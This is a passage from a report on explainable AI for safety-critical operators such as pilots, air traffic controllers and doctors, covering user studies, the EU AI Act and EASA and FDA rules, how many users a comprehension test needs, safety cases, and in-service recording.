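Many participants thought the detailed displays would be more useful in training, where trainees could see how the software works before using the plain version on duty. Two warned against introducing the software too early, because trainees might copy its methods before developing their own. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly describes an agent whose designers built a replay of each conflict and the agent's response for instructors and reviewers, but consider that much detail an unnecessary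 burden in routine operations. Controllers at Alicante, who helped design the runway assistant for the European project HAIKU, likewise wanted only the new sequence and a brief reason at busy times.

### Supervising a system that acts by itself

Jessie Chen and colleagues developed a widely used model, based on the three levels of situation awareness, of what information a system should give the person supervising it. The system should make clear what it is doing or trying to do, why, and what the supervisor should expect to happen next. As Sadler and colleagues describe the model, a supervisor doesn't always need all three. In an urgent situation, the action and its expected result may be enough, and the reasons may do harm if reading them delays the decision.

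If the invented adviser could turn the aircraft by itself, the short version of its message would be "Turning to B, landing in 27 minutes". This would save a few seconds but leave out the 34-knot crosswind and the age of the forecast, the two facts that could lead the crew to call the tower and stop the turn. Leaving out the reason is safer when the supervisor could not have checked it in time.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people directed a group of unmanned vehicles with the help of an AI agent. The agent recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. In three missions out of eight, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent lacked some outside information. As the agent explained more, people's performance and trust improved, while their workload and response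 times did not increase. Unlike the NASA trial, this one included wrong advice, so participants could not score well by accepting everything.

A reason can also be very short. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) studied drivers in a simulated car that braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred the reason alone and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but disliked the experience more.

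The result makes sense because a driver can feel the car braking but may not have seen the obstacle. It also suggests that "why" is too broad a category. "Obstacle ahead" takes a second to hear, and the driver can check it by looking at the road. A chart of what influenced the car's software would also explain why the car braked, but the driver would have no time to use it.

Supervisors also need to notice when a system habitually acts for a poor reason. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, control a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. Controllers noticed that Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk even when the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They could therefore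 point developers to a specific fault that a trust rating would not have revealed.

The controllers were thinking aloud, though, which probably made them look more closely, and they had no traffic of their own to manage. A controller responsible for the sector might have been too busy to attend to Hawk's 12 knots.

### Route advice for drivers in a coal mine

Shuttle cars carry coal from the cutting machine to a conveyor through dark, dusty tunnels, and the safe route changes as the machine moves. Pollard (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing*, tested an AI system that recommends routes. Six people tried it, including two shuttle car operators, a mechanic and a supervisor, and all but one currently worked in mining. They made 14 round trips in simulated cars in a web browser, then came back to repeat the test with an improved version.

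| Average per tester | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on which they followed the recommended route throughout | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| Response time per trip | 37.3 seconds | 32.8 seconds |
| Errors | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The improved version had an icon displaying Shapley-based explanations, but it also had sounds, easier ways to give feedback and the ability to mark several blocked tunnels. The testers had also practiced, and one said the second session was easier because the system had become familiar. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the explanations from these figures. They also don't show better judgment, because a wrong turn off the recommended route counted as an error and anyone who simply followed the route would have done well.

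The explanations probably didn't tell drivers what they wanted to know. One miner told Pollard, "I'd trust AI if it explained why a route is safer". According to the Shapley values, the first turn depended mainly on how far across the mine the destination was and which car the request came from. That reassured the developer that the model used sensible inputs, but it doesn't tell a driver which route avoids the traffic. Drivers in this mine layout also know the usual routes by heart, so they would need advice most when a blockage forced them onto an unfamiliar one. The model does not yet handle such complex cases well.

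### Preparing before the emergency

Recommendations do not always speed up decisions under time pressure. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots with recommendations decided no faster than pilots with only the list, because they had to check the system's choice, Casablanca. Pilots who had also received hints earlier in the flight decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots who received hints had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

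Preparation helped less in the other two scenarios. When an engine failed, pilots spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved. When Hamburg closed, they had plenty of time but had prepared for a problem that required landing quickly, and none of the versions made them significantly faster.

A doctor reading a written case learns about the patient and sees the advice at nearly the same time, whereas a pilot may have had two hours to learn which airports have wet runways. Using that time to inform the crew leaves them less to read when an emergency begins. Years of experience also shape how people respond to advice. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers at work, finds that they keep adjusting their trust in each tool to local conditions, and that much of this trust comes from experience they share with colleagues. A morning in a simulator can't reproduce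 that experience, and controllers who distrust a new display after an hour may think differently after a year.

Longer trials would help, but professionals are scarce and expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot 150 euros for about 90 minutes and recruited most of them through personal contacts. Seventeen experienced controllers took part in the final trial of TRUSTY, another European project, which concerned remotely operated control towers (ENAC, *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project*, 2025). The invented trial would need 72 pilots to detect a modest gain.

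Researchers get more data from small samples by testing each person under every condition, as MAHALO did. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but MAHALO's controllers saw each of two conflicts nine times. By the ninth time, they probably didn't need the conflict explained, whatever the display showed.

Researchers can improve these tests more easily by choosing better measures than by finding more pilots. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, records each decision before and after the advice. In the NASA experiment, a few scenarios with a faulty wind reading would have shown whether the pilots who trusted the planner more had also stopped noticing its mistakes.

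## Meeting the rules and judging whether the test results suffice

Developers who have tested an explanation with pilots or doctors still have to persuade a regulator, airline or hospital that the results are good enough. None of the main laws, proposals and standards sets a pass mark for comprehension, so developers have to choose one and defend it.

### What the rules demand

Five sources of rules or guidance matter most: the EU's AI Act, the aviation rules that EASA proposed in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support, the report of the MHRA workshop, and the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025).

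| | Status in December 2026 | Requires an explanation? | Requires it to be understandable? | Requires a test of users' understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only information for interpreting outputs | Yes | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law | Yes, for people affected by certain decisions | Yes | No |
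| EASA's 2024 objectives and 2025 proposal | Guidance, and a proposal awaiting its final text | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2024 objectives on explanations |
| FDA guidance | Not binding; revised in January 2026 | Only for software that is to avoid regulation as a device | Yes, by a health professional | No pass mark |
| MHRA workshop report | Not formal policy | Recommends it | Recommends criteria for each group of users | Recommends testing with users |
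| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary guidance since September 2025 | No | Comprehension is part of its definition | No, but it covers evaluation |

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply clear, comprehensible instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article entitles a doctor to the reasons for each output. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), written before the Act was adopted, similarly described explainability as only a possible part of human oversight.

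Article 9 may matter more for testing because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. The Act doesn't prescribe a comprehension test, but one would be the most direct way to show that overseers can interpret the output.

Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organization that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself* that EU and UK data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't cover critical infrastructure or most medical devices, but it can cover the triage of emergency patients. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation of a triage decision even if the nurse who made it had only the AI system's instructions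 for use.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport as examples of high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act, delayed the duties for such systems. According to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), it moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real.

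EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission can also limit the Act's application where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already have similar requirements for AI. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, including many industrial robots, but the Commission can add requirements for AI under the machinery regulation.

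The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA wrote its proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and includes explanations for operators under human-centered design. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

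For now, the 2024 objectives give developers more detail. Under EXP-11, EASA expects users to perceive an explanation correctly, comprehend it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. It doesn't specify how a developer should demonstrate this. Developers of cockpit systems can build on an existing rule, CS 25.1302, which requires flight decks that help crews avoid and manage errors. EASA acknowledges that the regulation on air traffic management has no equivalent rule for equipment design, so developers of systems that advise controllers have less to build on.

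### When an explanation replaces a regulator's review

US law gives developers of medical software an unusual reason to provide explanations. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by providing a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation, along with relevant information about the patient and a note of any that is missing.

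An explanation alone does not exempt software from being regulated as a medical device. Software that analyzes X-rays remains a device however well it explains its results, because another condition of the exemption excludes the analysis of medical images. The FDA also doesn't expect professionals to have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent, so software that recommends drug doses for a patient with severe sepsis would probably remain a device.

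EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools used by aviation organizations. Its September 2026 conference paper suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

Both approaches let a person's review replace some of the regulator's review. That is reasonable if the person can do the review and does it. But intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward looked at the explanations hardly more often when the recommended dose was unsafe than when it was safe. A developer who claims that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation should test whether those professionals can find an error in it, even if no regulator requires the test.

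The MHRA workshop report comes closest to calling for such evidence. Participants recommended carefully testing explanations with users to understand the risks, and suggested a standard template for written statements about how a system works. ISO/IEC defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behavior. By that definition, a developer can't show that a system is explainable without considering the audience, but the specification is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to test explainability.

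### Deciding which misunderstandings are critical

An average score is a poor pass mark because a pilot could answer 19 out of 20 questions about the invented adviser correctly and still wrongly believe that it receives live wind readings from the tower. A safer approach is to list the misunderstandings that could cause serious harm and count how many pilots have any of them.

The list should come from the same hazards as the specification. The developer asks what a crew would have to believe to make each dangerous mistake.

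| What a pilot wrongly believes | What the crew might do | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser uses live wind readings | Accept A on an old forecast and attempt a landing above the crosswind limit | Yes |
| Fuel alone determines how long the crew can wait | Reach B after the storms | Yes |
| "53 minutes of fuel left" excludes the 30-minute reserve | Plan as if the aircraft had 30 more minutes of fuel | Yes |
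| The adviser considers medical needs | Fly past an airport near a hospital with a seriously ill passenger | Yes |
| The adviser checks runway length before wind | Nothing different | No |

The developer should finalize this list before the test, because it is tempting to reclassify a misunderstanding as harmless after finding that three pilots have it. The list won't be complete, so the plan also needs a rule for misunderstandings that aren't on it. For example, two experienced pilots who took no part in the design could decide whether each new misunderstanding would lead to a listed hazard.

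A wrong answer can also be a slip. If a pilot picks the wrong airport and immediately corrects the mistake, the scorer can ask why and record both answers. The plan should specify before the test whether such a pilot passes. Counting every uncorrected error as a failure is the cautious choice.

### How many users it takes

Suppose that a share p of all the airline's pilots have at least one critical misunderstanding after training. The chance that n randomly chosen pilots all turn out to have none is

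> (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 percent confidence, the developer sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for p:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 15 pilots fails the test, 18 percent of the airline's pilots could still have a critical misunderstanding. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires testing 59 pilots without a failure, and lowering it to 1 percent requires 299.

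Medical device developers commonly test with about 15 users. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group for the final usability test. It draws on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which groups of 15 found an average of 97 percent of the known usability problems in a piece of software, and no group found fewer than 90 percent.

This sample size suits usability tests, which are mainly for finding problems. Investigators study the cause of each serious error instead of calculating a failure rate. A group of 15 has a 96 percent chance of including someone with a misunderstanding that affects one user in five, but only 54 percent if it affects one in 20. Developers could therefore use 15 people to find and fix the common misunderstandings, then test 59 new people to set an upper limit on how common the remaining ones are.

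The larger test needn't be very expensive, though recruiting the pilots would be harder than paying them. Researchers paid each pilot 150 euros in the simulated diversions to Hanover and Casablanca, so 59 pilots would receive 8,850 euros at the same rate.

Requiring a perfect result can also rule out good explanations. An explanation that leaves only 1 percent of pilots with a critical misunderstanding has just a 55 percent chance of passing a test with 59 pilots. A larger test can establish the same limit while allowing a few failures.

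| Pilots tested | Failures allowed | Highest true rate compatible with a pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% | 86% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

The developer has to choose one of these plans in advance. If 2 pilots out of 59 fail, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent, and the developer can't then add 65 more pilots and treat the test as the 124-pilot plan. Repeating a failed test also makes a misleading explanation more likely to pass. An explanation that misleads 5 percent of pilots has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-pilot test, but a 39 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The developer should improve the explanation after each failure and report every attempt.

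These figures are based on the number of pilots, not the number of answers, and apply only to the population the pilots came from. If 10 of the 59 are newly qualified and all 10 pass, up to 26 percent of newly qualified pilots could still have a critical misunderstanding. If newly qualified pilots are more likely to be misled, the developer needs to test more of them.

### Where the 5 percent comes from

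The limit should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. Suppose that in one diversion in 1,000, the adviser recommends an airport based on an outdated forecast and its warning fails. A crew that believes the wind reading is live accepts the advice, but others, such as the controller, catch the mistake four times out of five. If 5 percent of crews believe this, the error leads to a dangerous landing attempt in one diversion in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001). An airline that tolerates no more than that rate could accept a limit of 5 percent.

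The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions the limit depends on. If the controller catches only two of every five mistakes, the limit falls to 1.7 percent, and a test with 59 pilots is no longer enough. The calculation also treats a crew as one person. A second pilot adds some protection, but less if both pilots learned the same wrong thing in training.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that every crew without the misunderstanding rejects the bad advice. In the Hamburg simulation, most pilots who saw only recommendations followed them to Hanover despite a briefing on the adviser's limits. A low rate of misunderstanding is necessary but not sufficient, so the developer needs a separate pass mark for decisions. One option is to require that crews accept no more wrong advice with the explanation than without it, by a margin set in advance.

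A regulator may object to the whole calculation. EASA says in the summary of its flight-deck guidance that the probabilities of crew error are impossible to predict, which is a good reason not to present one in 100,000 as a forecast of accidents. But the test measures how many pilots have a particular false belief, which is easier to establish than how often crews will make mistakes in flight. Without the calculation, the airline would still have to choose a limit, and nobody could see why it chose 5 percent instead of 20.

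### Putting the result into a safety case

The test result supports one claim in the safety case. For the invented adviser, the claim could be that fewer than 5 percent of the airline's pilots have a critical misunderstanding after the standard training. The evidence is that none of 59 pilots chosen at random from the airline's roster failed the test. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is statistical. If 5 percent or more of the pilots had a critical misunderstanding, the chance of all 59 passing would be less than 5 percent.

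This claim supports the broader claim that crews can recognize when to reject the adviser's recommendation. The broader claim also needs the results on decisions and the evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

A safety case should also include the reasons to doubt it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, uses an approach called *Assurance 2.0*, which combines a positive account, a negative account and a statement of the remaining risk. A doubt that could defeat the argument is called a *defeater*, and the comprehension claim has several.

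| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers may be keener than other pilots | The airline chose pilots at random and all of them took part | Resolved |
| Pilots may forget what they learned | Test them again after six months | Open |
| The list of critical misunderstandings may be incomplete | Pilots also explained the adviser in their own words, and experts reviewed any false statements | Partly resolved |
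| Pilots may be more careful in a simulator | Record whether crews check old forecasts in service | Open |
| Pilots may understand the adviser but still follow bad advice | See the separate test of decisions | Depends on that test |

The person who approves the system can then decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. An airline might approve the adviser for six months on condition that the pilots take the test again, or allow it only at airports that report live wind. Knowing only that "59 out of 59 pilots passed" would give the airline no basis for either condition.

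### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

The manager who reads the safety case also needs to understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who created it understood the system. They think it is weaker evidence now because developers are under pressure to work faster, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and because AI can generate documents that appear coherent without anyone having understood the subject.

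One part of their two-part method, the *Understanding Basis*, documents why the available understanding is sufficient. It covers whether the argument is consistent, rests on evidence, and agrees with outside sources, and whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision. For example, it would have to justify the simplifying assumption that a crew behaves like one person.

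A *Personal Understanding Statement* then covers what the decision-maker has understood. It is a small safety case whose main claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. The claim has four parts: the decision itself, the reasons for framing it that way, the system and its surroundings, and the justification for considering the system safe. For each part, the person gives evidence of five abilities. An airline's head of safety might face questions like these invented examples.

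| Ability | Question about the diversion adviser |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why did the airline test 59 pilots instead of 15? |
| Reason | If the weather service starts updating its forecasts less often, which claims in the safety case are affected? |
| Predict | What will crews probably do if the adviser recommends an airport that other diverted flights have filled? |
| Challenge | Which piece of evidence is the weakest, and what would show that it is wrong? |
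| Revise | A crew reports that it mistook a forecast for a live reading. What should the airline change? |

The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters. The head of safety might not know how the developer trained the model, and might reasonably rely on an engineer for that. They would have less excuse for not knowing which airports the adviser can't assess. Barrett and colleagues include a place for unease, because a vague feeling that something is wrong can help a person find a real flaw.

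Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They also applied it to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty is much greater. They report that the method led them to change the decision, the system and its safety justification. They also found that companies using advanced AI models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide. An airline whose adviser ran on a language model would lack this evidence too.

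Barrett and colleagues devised tests for the five abilities but have not tried them on people. They can therefore show that it is possible to write such a statement, but not that a good statement distinguishes managers who understand a system from those who don't. People tend to overrate their understanding, and a manager could ask a language model to write the statement. It would be sensible for an independent assessor to ask the questions in person, including some the manager hasn't seen.

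The method would also be useful for rejecting a system. If nobody at the airline can explain why the adviser is safe enough, that is a reason to delay it, even if the safety case looks complete. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A manager can't answer that question without being able to predict what crews will do when the adviser is wrong.

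### What to record in service

Even 59 pilots provide only a limited sample of what will happen in service. EASA's objective EXP-09 requires developers to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after an operation, how the system behaved and interacted with its users. EASA gives three purposes for these records.

- The airline uses them to check whether crews are operating the system safely. This monitoring belongs in its existing safety management system.
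- The developer uses them to detect deviations from expected behavior, including problems in how people use the system and gradual changes in its inputs.
- Accident investigators use them to reconstruct the sequence of events. If the system is on board an aircraft, this requires memory that can survive a crash and keep data for a long time without power.

Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and continue for as long as the system operates. For safety monitoring, the data should show what went wrong, when and how severely, along with the inputs and outputs before and during the problem. Investigators also need to see when communication between the system and its users broke down, which may require recording voices or actions at a workstation. EASA adds that the people entitled to the data need the tools and documentation to read it.

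As well as inputs and outputs, the developer should record the exact message, the software version, whether the crew opened the fuller explanation, and what they did next. Inputs and outputs alone wouldn't show whether the crew had understood the adviser. If a crew called the tower before accepting B, they had probably noticed the age of the forecast. If they accepted B within four seconds, they may have recognized a good option or not read the reason at all, and the airline would have to ask them which.

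Pilots who fear disciplinary action are unlikely to report having misunderstood the adviser, so the quality of the evidence depends partly on protecting them from punishment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as demanding that pilots' data be protected from punitive and commercial use.

### When to test again

EASA told Halldale that its current proposal doesn't allow certified systems to keep learning during operation. Developers have to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. That process is a natural time to check whether the comprehension test results still apply.

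| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New wording, layout or language | The questions that the change could affect, with pilots who haven't taken the test |
| Retrained model with the same inputs | Faithfulness first, then comprehension if recommendations or reasons have changed |
| New input, such as live wind | Everything, including with pilots who know the old version |
| New limit or a wider range of airports | Predictions near the new limit or at the new airports |
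| New group of users, or new training | The full test with that group or with pilots who took that training |
| Long absence from the adviser | A short individual check before the pilot uses it again |

After retraining a model, the developer can run the old and new versions on 1,000 recorded diversions. If both give the same recommendations and reasons in every case, there is little need to test pilots again. If the recommendation changes in 30 cases, the pattern of the changes matters more than their number. Scattered changes might not affect what pilots should expect, but if all 30 are at airports with wet runways, part of the pilots' training could now be wrong.

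An improvement can also create a new misunderstanding. Suppose the adviser starts to receive live wind readings from half the airports. Pilots who trained on the old version may call the tower unnecessarily, which wastes a little time. Those who train on the new version may assume every reading is live, including at airports that still provide only forecasts. A comprehension test of the old version would not detect this mistake.

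People's understanding can decline even if the software and the staff stay the same. Suppose crews called the tower in 80 percent of diversions with an old forecast during the adviser's first year, but in only 40 percent during its third. They may have forgotten that the adviser relies on forecasts, or they may remember it and have stopped checking because the forecasts were usually right. The airline should retest them to find out which, since more training would help with forgetting but probably not with complacency.
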